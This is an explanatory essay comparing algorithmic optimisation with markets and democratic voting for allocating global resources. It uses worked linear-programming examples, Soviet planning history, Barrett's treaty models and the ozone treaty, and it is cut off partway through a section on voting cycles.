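# Should optimisation models govern global resources? Algorithmic allocation compared with markets and democratic politics

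## How optimisation, markets and votes each allocate resources

Resource allocation means dividing scarce things, such as land, water, fuel or vaccine doses, among competing people and uses. Most societies do this through a mixture of markets, where people buy and sell, and politics, where voters or their representatives set budgets, quotas and rights. In mathematical optimisation, someone instead writes down the available choices, the limits on those choices and a goal. This description is called an optimisation model, and an algorithm uses it to compute the choice that best meets the goal within the limits. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1975) listed animal feed, warehousing, oil refining and investment in electric power among the early applications.

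Those problems arise inside one enterprise or industry, but a much larger proposal is to allocate the resources of a whole economy, or of the world, in the same way. That would take a central optimiser, a single body or system that computes an allocation for everyone and has the power to carry it out. The idea goes back to the planned economies of the twentieth century. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, describes a resurgence of interest in computerised central planning and links it closely to AI, since both draw on optimisation, game theory and machine learning.

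### Two crops and one supply of water

A small farming valley is enough to show the mechanics. It has 120 units of water and 80 units of land, and its farmers can grow grain or cotton. A unit of grain needs 1 unit of water and 1 of land. A unit of cotton needs 3 of water and 1 of land. A planner also has to state how much each crop is worth, and gives grain a weight of 2 and cotton a weight of 3. With *g* for the amount of grain and *c* for the amount of cotton, the problem reads:

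- maximise 2*g* + 3*c*
- with *g* + 3*c* no more than 120 (water)
- and *g* + *c* no more than 80 (land)
- and neither *g* nor *c* below zero

The first line is the objective function, the formula that scores each allocation. The other lines are constraints, which every allocation must satisfy. This is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, with no squares or products of *g* and *c*.

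With only two crops, the problem can be solved by hand. On a graph, the possible plans form a four-sided figure. Because the objective is a weighted sum, at least one corner is always among the best plans, so it is enough to check the corners. Growing nothing scores 0. Growing only grain uses up the land at 80 units and scores 160. Growing only cotton uses up the water at 40 units, leaves half the land idle and scores 120. At the last corner, water and land run out together. Subtracting the land equation from the water equation leaves 2*c* = 40, which gives 20 cotton and 60 grain, and the highest score, 180. The best plan is three-quarters grain even though cotton has the higher weight, because a unit of cotton needs three times as much water as a unit of grain.

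If the valley has one more unit of water, the same two equations yield 59.5 grain and 20.5 cotton, and the score rises to 180.5. If it instead has one more unit of land, with water back at 120, they yield 61.5 grain and 19.5 cotton, and the score is 181.5. These gains, 0.5 for water and 1.5 for land, are the shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the objective would rise if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. Shadow prices are calculated from the model, and nobody has to pay them. They hold only within a range. Once the valley has 240 units of water, it can plant all its land with cotton, and more water no longer raises the score.

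With shadow prices, a farmer can also test a new use of the resources without solving the whole problem again. Suppose the farmer proposes growing flax, which needs 2 units of water and 1 of land, and the planner gives it a weight of 2.2. Those resources are worth 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5 in their present use, so growing flax would lower the score.

### The same valley under a market and under a vote

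In a market, nobody states weights. Suppose merchants pay 2 for a unit of grain and 3 for a unit of cotton, and farmers rent land and buy water from many competing owners. If water and land both start at a price of 1, grain costs 2 to grow and breaks even, while cotton costs 4 and loses money. Everyone therefore grows grain, and 40 units of water go unsold. The owners of the unsold water cut their price. Cheaper water makes both crops profitable, so farmers bid against each other for land and its rent rises. Prices stop changing when water costs 0.5 and land 1.5. Grain then costs exactly 2 to grow and cotton exactly 3, and growing 60 units of grain and 20 of cotton uses all the land and water on sale.

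Those are the planner's shadow prices and the planner's plan. Koopmans gave the general conditions for this match: every process in use makes zero profit, no available process makes a positive profit, any good not fully used has a price of zero, and no price is negative. A plan and a set of prices that satisfy all four are optimal, whether a ministry computed them or traders reached them by bargaining. The result depends on competition, because an owner who held most of the water could withhold some and charge more. It also depends on linearity. Koopmans warned that where large-scale production is more productive than small-scale production, competition breaks down and good planning becomes much harder to compute.

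The match also depends on the merchants' prices equalling the planner's weights, and those prices depend on what buyers can pay. If a rich buyer abroad offers 7 for cotton while grain stays at 2, the most profitable use of the water is to grow 40 units of cotton and no grain. The switch comes at a cotton price of 6. A family in the valley that needs grain can influence this outcome only with the money it has to bid. A planner who kept the weights at 2 for grain and 3 for cotton would still grow grain, though people disagree about who should set such weights.

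Now suppose a hundred residents vote on what the valley grows. Of these, 45 want only grain, 30 want 70 grain and 10 cotton, and 25 want the planner's 60 grain and 20 cotton. Everyone prefers plans closer to their favourite. If the plan with the most first choices wins, the valley grows only grain. If residents vote on the plans two at a time, the 70-and-10 plan wins, beating all-grain by 55 votes to 45 and the planner's by 75 to 25. The same preferences therefore produce different harvests under the two voting rules.

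The 70-and-10 plan scores 170 by the planner's formula, ten less than the optimum. The valley is not necessarily worse off, because the voters never agreed to the formula. Their ballots count equally, whatever each voter owns, and record which plan a voter prefers but not how strongly. Real electorates rarely vote on crop plans. They elect representatives, who write the rules on water rights, taxes and subsidies, and farmers then trade within those rules.

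### From plywood to the national plan

The mathematics behind optimisation models grew out of an industrial problem. In 1938 the Laboratory of the Plywood Trust, a Soviet industrial body, asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematics professor in Leningrad, how to distribute raw materials to get the most out of its equipment. Kantorovich recalled in *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, that the usual advice to compare all the corners of the set of possible solutions was useless, because even simple problems had an enormous number of them. He then noticed that cutting materials, loading machines, routing freight and sowing fields involved problems of the same mathematical form.

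Kantorovich published a method for planning production in 1939, in a booklet that reached most Western readers only in translation, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960). His first example has seven machines of three types making an item that consists of two parts. If each machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the shop produces 77 complete items. If each machine does more of what it is relatively good at, the shop produces 86, a gain of 11 per cent with no new equipment. To find such plans in larger cases, Kantorovich looked for one number per part, which he called a resolving multiplier and which is the same thing as a shadow price, instead of searching through the possible assignments directly. He showed that the right multipliers settle most of the assignments at once, and that the remaining ties can be settled by keeping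 the numbers of the two parts in balance.

One of his sections deals with a problem much like the valley's. A delegate to the Communist Party's congress had complained that barley grew better in the north of his province and wheat in the south, while the planning commission divided the acreage of every crop equally among the regions. Kantorovich wrote the problem out with a yield for each crop on each plot, and added a limit on irrigation water. He took the proportions between crops from the state plan, instead of using weights, and maximised the harvest in those proportions. This method still depends on the planner's judgement because, as Cosma Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), planners must choose either relative values or ratios. In the valley, a fixed ratio of three grain to one cotton gives 60 grain and 20 cotton, while a ratio of one to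 one gives 30 of each and leaves a quarter of the land idle.

These problems also arose outside the Soviet system, although Kantorovich believed in 1939 that most were peculiar to it, because capitalists chose what to make by profit while Soviet enterprises had to fulfil a plan. Koopmans, who did not know of Kantorovich's work, met a problem of the same form in wartime Washington, where, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, he was trying to route empty merchant ships. George Dantzig and his colleagues built the general theory again to solve scheduling problems for the United States Air Force. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics.

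By his own account, Kantorovich was most attracted by the step from single problems to "the whole national economy". He drafted a book on it during the war but could not publish it until 1959. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975), he reasoned from the fact that a market economy generates prices, rents and interest rates that anyone can observe, while a planned economy does not. Soviet officials had to set these figures themselves, and it was disputable whether publicly owned land should have a rent at all. A ministry also could not settle every detail of such a large economy. If planners computed shadow prices for the whole economy and gave them to local managers, the managers could see whether a decision that looked good for their factory was good for the country.

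Economists had by then been arguing for decades over whether a planned economy could allocate resources rationally at all. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which sides with the critics of planning, dates the debate from an article that Ludwig von Mises published in 1920 in reply to Otto Neurath, who advocated planning without money. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins joined Mises in criticising planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner were the best-known defenders of socialist planning. The classic phase of the debate ended around 1945, the year Hayek published his best-known essay on the subject, before computers or linear programming could play any part.

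Aron Katsenelinboigen, who worked on Soviet optimal planning methods for some fifteen years, gives a political reason for the leaders' support in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986). Mathematics and computers seemed to offer a way to improve the economy without threatening the leaders' power to appoint managers, as market reform would have. The state founded research institutes and computer centres and trained about a hundred doctors of science and a thousand candidates of science in the field, but Katsenelinboigen found no significant effect on the economy, whose growth kept slowing. The State Planning Committee opened a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s and demoted it to a subdepartment about ten years later.

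This is one participant's account, and we cannot use it to separate the method's value from the problems that held the Soviet economy back. Kantorovich cited real uses, including long-term plans for some branches of industry and the allocation of farm production among regions. But he conceded that many applications were one-off, and that managers answered to actual prices and official targets instead of his valuations. So his results were mostly advice that planners were free to ignore.

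### Four degrees of delegation

That detail matters, because the phrase "letting a model allocate resources" covers several quite different arrangements. In the valley a water board could delegate to its model in any of these ways:

1. **Advice.** The board reads the computed plan of 60 grain and 20 cotton and then makes its own decision.
2. **Setting prices.** The board charges the computed prices, 0.5 for water and 1.5 for land, and farmers decide what to grow.
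3. **Setting quantities.** The board turns the computed plan into quotas, and each farmer receives a fixed amount of water and land for a fixed crop.
4. **Execution.** Software computes the plan and also carries it out, opening the sluices and transferring the payments without anyone's approval at each step.

A model that sets prices, imposes quotas or carries out its own plan can be a central optimiser if it covers everyone. An advisory model cannot, however good its advice, because it has no power to enforce it. The four arrangements also differ in who can stop a bad plan. A board can reject a model's advice, and farmers who face set prices can decline to buy. Farmers under quotas have to break the rules or petition the board. If the software carries out the plan itself, the only people who can stop it may be those able to switch it off.

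Kantorovich's circle leaned towards setting prices. Shalizi describes the scheme as one in which planners "needn't govern men, nor even administer things, but only set prices", but adds that, as far as anyone knows, the prices are no easier to compute than the plan. Prices also fail to settle what the valley's farmers grow, because grain and cotton both break even exactly at prices of 0.5 and 1.5. If all the farmers chose grain, none would lose money, but 40 units of water would go to waste. The board would have to watch for unsold water and act on it, or issue some quotas.

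In practice, Soviet planners set quantities, mostly without optimising anything. Samothrakis describes how officials at Gosplan, the state planning agency, used statistics and party directives to match the output of each product against the demand for it, by hand, over months of back and forth. They aimed for a plan whose parts fitted together, which could still be far from the best one available.

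### Which resources are global

A resource is global here when its use in one country changes what people in other countries can have, and no single government controls the supply. The valley's water is local unless the river flows into another country.

The atmosphere is the clearest example. Because greenhouse gases mix around the world wherever people emit them, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externality. Countries can also free ride, benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts without sharing the cost. The oceans pose similar problems, since fish swim across borders and much of the sea lies outside any state's territory.

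Vaccines in a pandemic are different because companies make and sell them. They become a global resource while supply is short, because a dose that goes to one country is unavailable to others and an uncontrolled outbreak can spread across borders. Food and energy always have owners and prices. Trade makes them global, because a drought or an export ban in one large exporting country raises prices for importers on other continents.

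An optimisation model can treat a shared limit of this sort as one more constraint. Shalizi points out that the mathematics allows a planner to cap pollution, and that the shadow price of the cap then measures how much more the economy could produce if it polluted slightly more. He identifies this as the logic behind cap-and-trade schemes, in which a government fixes total emissions and firms trade permits. Suppose that each unit of cotton in the valley releases a tonne of some gas, and that a treaty allows the valley 10 tonnes. The best plan becomes 70 grain and 10 cotton. Water is no longer scarce, so its shadow price drops to zero, while the shadow price of land becomes 2 and that of permission to emit another tonne is 1. Governments negotiated the cap, but either a permit market or a model could find the price of 1. Managing the atmosphere therefore rarely means choosing just one of the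 three methods, because someone has to decide on the cap before a market or a model can price emissions.

### Comparing real institutions with real ones

It is easy to rig a comparison between these methods. An enthusiast for optimisation can compare the score of 180 with a parliament controlled by lobbyists, and an enthusiast for markets can compare the textbook story of falling water prices with the queues of the Soviet Union. In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz objected to this habit, which he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap, and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz thought the analyst should compare the arrangements that people could actually have, all of them flawed, and use the ideal only as a standard for measuring them. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*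 (2021), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes his argument at length.

Demsetz criticised economists who diagnosed market failures and prescribed government remedies as if officials would carry them out exactly as designed. An optimiser needs the same scrutiny, because its ideal version comes with a number, which makes it unusually vivid. Koopmans observed that perfect competition and perfect planning would each allocate resources efficiently, but that "neither occurs in reality". Any reason to prefer one therefore has to come from how each goes wrong in practice.

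A small error in the valley's data can change which plan scores highest. Suppose the true supply of water is 105 units instead of the 120 in the model. The computed plan still calls for 60 grain and 20 cotton, so the water runs out. If the shortage falls entirely on cotton, 5 units of it fail and the harvest scores 165. The planner's predicted score of 180 was unattainable with that little water. The voters' plan of 70 grain and 10 cotton needs only 100 units of water, so it still scores 170. The voters were lucky, and with some other numbers the computed plan would have stayed ahead.

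Kantorovich anticipated the objection that planning data are unreliable, and gave crop yields and water needs as examples. He replied that someone who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but someone who picks the 500 largest out of 1,000 can hardly go wrong overall. This is a good argument when a planner makes many separate decisions with unrelated errors, but it is much weaker when one plan covers everybody and a single wrong figure affects all of it.

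The rule also limits what either side can conclude from history. Gosplan's record is strong evidence against planning by hand under a one-party state, but much weaker evidence against optimisation, which Gosplan hardly used. Nobody has built an optimiser with authority over the world's resources, so neither side can cite its record. The available evidence comes from models that advise governments and optimisers that run smaller systems, and the fair comparison is with markets and legislatures as they actually perform.

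## The case for a central optimiser

The market and the planner produced the same harvest in the farming valley because every cost had a price. Suppose that chemicals from the cotton fields drain into a lake in the next valley, where each unit of cotton kills fish worth 1.5. Merchants still pay 3 for cotton, so the farmers still grow 60 grain and 20 cotton. The harvest is worth 180 and the fishers lose 30, which leaves the two valleys with 150 between them. Growing only grain would leave them with 160. The farmers have no reason to switch, because they do not pay for the fish. A vote among the farming valley's residents would also exclude the fishers, who live elsewhere. A planner responsible for both valleys would subtract 1.5 from the value of cotton and choose grain.

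People who favour a central optimiser think that markets and elections handle many of the world's most serious problems badly, because prices leave out costs that fall on strangers and elections leave out foreigners and people not yet born. Chowdhury, in *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, writes that elections gather preferences only now and then and within national borders, while markets register what people are willing to pay. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite research finding that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which scientists think development is safe. They also point out that efficiency alone may not help, because a firm that learns to make its product with less energy often responds by making more of it. A cap on total energy use would stop the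 extra production from cancelling out the savings.

Chowdhury wants AI to help large groups of people deliberate, and O'Neill and colleagues want economies to aim for enough rather than a maximum. Neither work concludes that a machine should make the decisions, but an advocate of central optimisation can accept their diagnosis and argue that only a decision-maker with authority over everyone can act on it.

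### Ten countries and one atmosphere

A small model, adapted from one the economist Scott Barrett used to study treaties, shows how much competing states can lose. Ten identical countries share an atmosphere, and each can cut, or abate, its own emissions. Each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, whichever country does it. Abating *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so its marginal cost, the cost per unit of abating slightly more, is *q*. If *Q* is the total abatement of all ten, a country's net gain is *Q* − *q*²/2.

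A country acting alone keeps abating until further abatement would cost it more than it gains, which happens at 1 unit. If all ten countries do this, total abatement is 10 units. Each country gains 10 and pays 0.5, for a net gain of 9.5.

If the countries act jointly, they value each unit of abatement at 10, its worth to all of them combined. Each country therefore abates until going further would cost more than 10 per unit, which happens at 10 units. Total abatement is 100 units, and each country bears a cost of 50 and has a net gain of 50. A central optimiser that maximised the sum of the ten countries' net gains would order the same plan, raising the total from 95 to 500.

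But suppose nine countries abate 10 and one goes back to abating 1. Total abatement is then 91, and the defector pays only 0.5, so it nets 90.5. The other nine net 41 each. Abating 1 is the best choice for each country whatever the others do. All ten can see that joint action would make them more than five times better off, yet each still has a reason to leave the work to the rest.

### How large a treaty can hold itself together

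Countries have signed many treaties, but no third party can make a state keep its promise, as Barrett (1995) explains in *The economics of international agreements*. The International Court of Justice cannot force a state to defend itself, or to accept a punishment if it loses. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

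Barrett assumes that the members of a treaty choose whatever abatement is best for them as a group. With *k* members, a unit is worth *k* to the group, so each member abates *k* units. Each outsider still abates 1. The results for ten countries are:

| Members | Each member abates | Member's net gain | Outsider's net gain | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |
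| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 22 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 82 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 100 |

A member deciding whether to leave compares the benefits it would lose with the abatement costs it would save. If it leaves, it cuts its own abatement from *k* to 1, and each of the *k* − 1 remaining members cuts by 1 because the group has one fewer country to benefit. Total abatement falls by 2(*k* − 1), so the leaver loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits. It saves *k*²/2 − 1/2 in costs, or (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2. The loss is at least as large as the saving only if *k* is 3 or less.

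In a treaty of four, a country would lose 6 and save 7.5 by leaving, so it leaves. In a treaty of three, it would lose 4 and save 4, and Barrett assumes that it stays. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members. Total abatement is then 16, compared with 100 under the best plan.

The limit of three members does not depend on the number of countries in the world, so it would be the same with 190 countries as with ten. With 190, the treaty would raise total abatement from 190 to 196, while full cooperation would raise it to 36,100. When a country leaves the treaty, the remaining members abate less, but one departure changes their abatement so little that the punishment is weak.

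The figure of three depends on the assumptions about costs and benefits. In a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett tests four versions of the model and finds stable treaties with anywhere from no members to all of them. But when many countries share a resource, a treaty in the model attracts most of them only if full cooperation would achieve little more than acting alone. Barrett also examined a different model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish past behaviour. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) suggests, based on both models, that treaties can do little. Real countries differ, which makes it easier to see who might join first but also means that more than one treaty could be stable.

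### Why prevention is a shared good

Preventing a catastrophe is much like abatement, except that the benefit is a lower chance of harm. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and would cost each of ten countries 1,000. A monitoring programme that costs 20 a year would halve that chance, saving each country 5 a year on average and the ten together 50. The programme is worth two and a half times its cost, but no country would pay for it alone. The same reasoning applies to sharing vaccines.

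Competing firms have a further reason to spend too little on precautions, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If a laboratory accident would do 1,000 of damage and the company that runs the laboratory is worth 50, other people would bear most of the loss. A precaution that lowered the chance of an accident by one percentage point would be worth 10 to society but only 0.5 to the company. Rivals who skipped the precaution could also charge less. Governments can correct this inside their borders with regulation and compulsory insurance, but a country that does so may lose business to countries that do not.

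These problems are worse when the benefits of a decision are delayed. A government that builds a flood wall pays for it now, but the flood may come under a different government or never, and if the wall works, voters see nothing happen. An optimiser could count damage twenty years ahead without depending on elections in the meantime, so people who want to insulate decisions from politics, including Henrik Skaug Sætra in a defence of technocracy by AI, can present the lack of elections as an advantage.

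### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that US voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Relief mostly meant payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who lost their crops. Preparedness included flood control, earthquake planning and firefighter training.

Healy and Malhotra combined federal spending records, disaster damage estimates and results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 for more than 3,000 counties. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for nationwide swings, the damage the county had suffered and how it had voted before. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.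 Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra measured how far preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles reduced later damage. An increase of 1 per cent in that spending went with a fall of about 0.1 per cent in damage. Because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and the spending only $670 million over two cycles, each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. After allowing for interest and for the wear of flood walls and equipment, they estimated the total value of a dollar spent on preparedness at about $15. That is an average over past projects, and they expected the next project to be worth somewhat less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

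Federal spending shifted as the votes would suggest. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief before the 1988 election, and about 5 cents before the 2004 election. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, even after allowing for the damage they had suffered.

The study's own tests count against the idea that this result arises because voters cannot see past the next election. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They did respond to money paid directly to individuals, but relief spent on collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Almost all preparedness money goes to collective purposes, so the study could not establish whether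 voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to individuals.

Surveys also suggest that voters care about prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports majority support for prevention among voters of both parties, and among people with little trust in government. Survey respondents give up nothing by expressing support, so their answers are weaker evidence than votes. But people may want prevention and still fail to reward it at the polls, because they never hear about the levee or cannot tell whether it was a good one.

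If that is the problem, there are less drastic remedies than removing the decision from politics. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness, through a programme that involved residents and businesses. Healy and Malhotra report that the president's party did 1.9 per cent better in those places than elsewhere, compared with the previous election, though they could not rule out other causes. Their study therefore gives good reason to think that elections in this period held back spending on preparedness, which was very productive, but less reason to think that elections must have this effect.

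### One decision-maker for the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for putting a single authority above competing states. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and that enforced itself. It could leave most of life to its inhabitants, much as a liberal state does.

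According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. States could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war. No country or small group could use a decisive technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. Bostrom also worries about very long-run competition, in which those who reproduce or expand fastest crowd out everyone else, whether or not anyone would want the resulting world. Independent agencies might foresee this outcome and still be unable to stop, since any that held back would be overtaken.

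In the ten-country model, a singleton could order each country to abate 10 units and punish any that refused. The countries could then achieve the gain from 95 to 500 without having to trust one another. Neither a market nor a set of national elections can offer this advantage.

Bostrom is also clear about the danger. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Under a singleton these protections disappear, so if it goes wrong, the whole civilisation does too. Surveillance and other security technology might make a bad singleton permanent. Bostrom adds that trying to create one by force could itself be disastrous. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but he did not claim it would be good.

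His argument is also more about power than calculation. A singleton need not optimise anything, and a dictator with no optimisation model would satisfy the definition. To make the argument a case for a central *optimiser*, an advocate has to add that the authority would maximise something worth maximising and would know how.

### Three proposals for planning

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that large-scale planning already works inside companies. At Walmart, whose operation is as large as some national economies, managers and software decide where stock goes, rather than having stores and warehouses bid against one another for it. Phillips and Rozworski contrast this with the American retailer Sears, which reorganised its departments as competing units and then declined. They want to put the techniques of corporate planning under democratic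 control.

New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* sums up this argument in a question: "If capitalists can plan, why can't socialists?" One answer is that Walmart plans inside a market. It can look up the price of a lorry or an hour's work, and it has a single goal, profit. Its plan also leaves out costs that fall on other people, as the cotton farmers' did. The example is evidence that a large organisation can coordinate itself without internal markets, but it doesn't show how that organisation should treat everybody else.

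In *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022), Troy Vettese and Drew Pendergrass propose returning half of the planet to wild nature to protect species and absorb carbon. The other half would have to support everyone, so they also propose a largely vegan diet, renewable power and limits on energy use. They draw on Neurath's idea of planning without money and on Kantorovich's linear programming. Planners would use models to work out which combinations of land, food and energy are possible, then present several plans for people to choose among politically.

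Jacque Fresco, an American designer who founded the Venus Project, went much further. His "resource-based economy" would have no money, barter or debt, and the world's resources would be the common heritage of all its people. Sensors and computers would track stocks and needs, and automated factories would supply goods without charge. Fresco believed that technology could produce enough for everyone, and that most political questions would then become technical ones for scientific method to answer.

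The proposals differ most in what they leave for people to decide. Fresco comes closest to letting software execute the plan by itself. Vettese and Pendergrass would set quantities only after a political choice. Phillips and Rozworski care more about who controls planning than about any particular algorithm. The proposals also differ on scarcity. Fresco expected abundance, whereas *Half-Earth Socialism* is about living within tight limits. If Fresco was wrong about abundance, his computers would have to ration goods, which means deciding whose needs come first.

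### Knowing the best plan and enforcing it

All three proposals mainly describe how an economy would run once people had accepted a common plan. In the free-riding model, the only obstacle is getting countries to accept one. Each of the ten countries has all the information and computing power it needs to work out that they should all abate 10 units, but each still does better by abating 1. A faster computer or a more intelligent adviser would not change the payoffs.

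If the other nine countries would keep abating 10 units, a defector gains 40.5, so any fine above 40.5 would deter it. The fine is easy to calculate, but it is hard to find anyone who can collect it from a sovereign state. A company like Walmart can dismiss warehouse managers who don't comply, which is one reason why planning inside a firm is a poor guide to planning among states.

A country deciding whether to give the optimiser the power to punish, as an advocate might propose, faces the original choice again. If nine countries accept the optimiser and one stays out, the outsider nets 81.5, but it would net only 50 by joining. The countries could agree that the optimiser takes over only if all ten sign. Each would then net 50 if all signed and 9.5 otherwise, so each would seem to have good reason to sign. But if one refused anyway, the other nine would net 41.5 each by going ahead without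 it and only 9.5 by giving up, so their threat to give up is hard to believe.

Better calculation could still help. Satellites and software can make cheating easier to detect. Where countries differ, a model might find a bargain that negotiators had missed, such as a payment that leaves both a rich and a poor country better off. It might also settle honest disagreements about how much damage emissions do. All of this is useful to a treaty, but it is only advice, and a country that gains by free riding can keep doing so even if it accepts every figure.

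The history of climate treaties fits this account fairly well. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that emissions instead rose by 32 per cent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target on their own, and all four missed it.

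The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was a much more sophisticated attempt. It gave rich countries emission limits for 2008 to 2012 and let them trade, so that cuts could be made where they were cheapest. In the language of optimisation, it aimed to give emissions one shadow price everywhere. Barrett calls this design elegant, and thinks it failed because nobody could enforce it. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target. A country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus an extra 30 per cent, in the next period. But the penalty depended on that country's consent, since it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it.

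States do sometimes enforce agreements on one another. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might be decisive. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett notes that trade is easier to police than the atmosphere because a country can withhold its trade from another but not a stable climate.

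### How states protected the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample to the pessimistic version of the free-riding model. Chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The damage affects every country, so each could have waited for the others to act. Instead, governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals back. Barrett judges that by 1998 it was clear the treaty would protect the ozone layer almost as well as anyone could. Many of these chemicals are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites an estimate that the treaty had already cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

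The negotiators achieved this result by changing the payoffs, without a central authority to compute or impose it. Members agreed not to trade with non-members in the chemicals or in products that contained them, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. In the ten-country model, a loss of more than 31.5 would be enough to keep the tenth country in, even after the other nine had adjusted their abatement. Members never had to carry out the threat, but it was believable because they had their own reasons to do so. Without the ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

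Poorer countries had a further reason to join. They received more time to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries covered their costs. By July 2007 the rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. The limits were permanent. Governments started with limits that countries would keep, although these were not the best plan, and tightened them repeatedly as substitutes improved.

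Barrett warns against treating the ozone treaty as a model for the climate, because ozone was an unusually favourable case. Replacing the chemicals cost little relative to the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer. The companies that made them were also well placed to make and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market. Greenhouse gases come from almost every part of the economy, and cutting them requires changes to power stations, transport and farms. Barrett also expected gradual warming to benefit some countries and harm others, so countries have less of a common interest in preventing it.

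The trade ban would be harder to copy too. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for a banned gas, but cannot tell by inspecting a steel bar how much carbon dioxide was released in making it. Two identical bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on where the electricity came from. Montreal's negotiators had considered banning goods made with the ozone-destroying chemicals but not containing them, and dropped the idea after experts advised that it was impractical. A blunter threat, such as a general tariff on countries that refuse to cut emissions, would raise the question of who had the right to decide what each country owed, and might start a trade war.

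Barrett suggested dividing the climate problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced by whatever means suited it. Some cuts would then cost more than necessary, because countries could no longer shift effort freely from one gas or industry to another, but he thought the extra cost was worth accepting. A single global optimiser would instead find the cheapest combination of cuts across the whole world, and would then need the power to make every country carry out its share.

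## Choosing what to maximise

The goal in the climate example was easy to state. All ten countries were identical and measured their gains in the same unit, so adding the gains together seemed uncontroversial. In the farming valley, the planner had to weight grain at 2 and cotton at 3 before the algorithm could start.

Suppose the planner raises cotton's weight from 3 to 7, the price that the rich buyer abroad offered. The algorithm then switches to 40 cotton and no grain, as the market did, because that plan scores 280 and the old one 260. Which resources count as scarce also depends on the weights. No physical fact has changed, but half the land is now idle, so its shadow price drops from 1.5 to 0, while that of water rises from 0.5 to about 2.33.

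The planner doesn't always need an exact weight for cotton, since any value between 2 and 6 leads to the same plan. But the planner cannot learn from a survey of soil or rainfall whether the right weight is 5 or 7. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* points out that a planner for a whole economy cannot just maximise profit, as a company does, because the planner sets the prices that determine profit. Money is also a claim on goods that other people produce, so it makes no sense for an economy to accumulate claims on itself.

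A very capable AI system might learn far more than any planner about what the residents want. But the residents want different things, so the system would still need a rule for combining their wishes, and a better algorithm would not provide one. The usual options are to let people vote, add up their welfare or let experts decide.

### Votes that go in circles

Three residents have to choose between growing only grain, the mixed plan of 60 grain and 20 cotton, and only cotton. Ana cares most about food. Ben wants cotton to sell but would like some grain as well. Carla thinks the valley should buy machinery for a single crop, preferably cotton.

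| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All grain | Mixed | All cotton |
| Ben | Mixed | All cotton | All grain |
| Carla | All cotton | All grain | Mixed |

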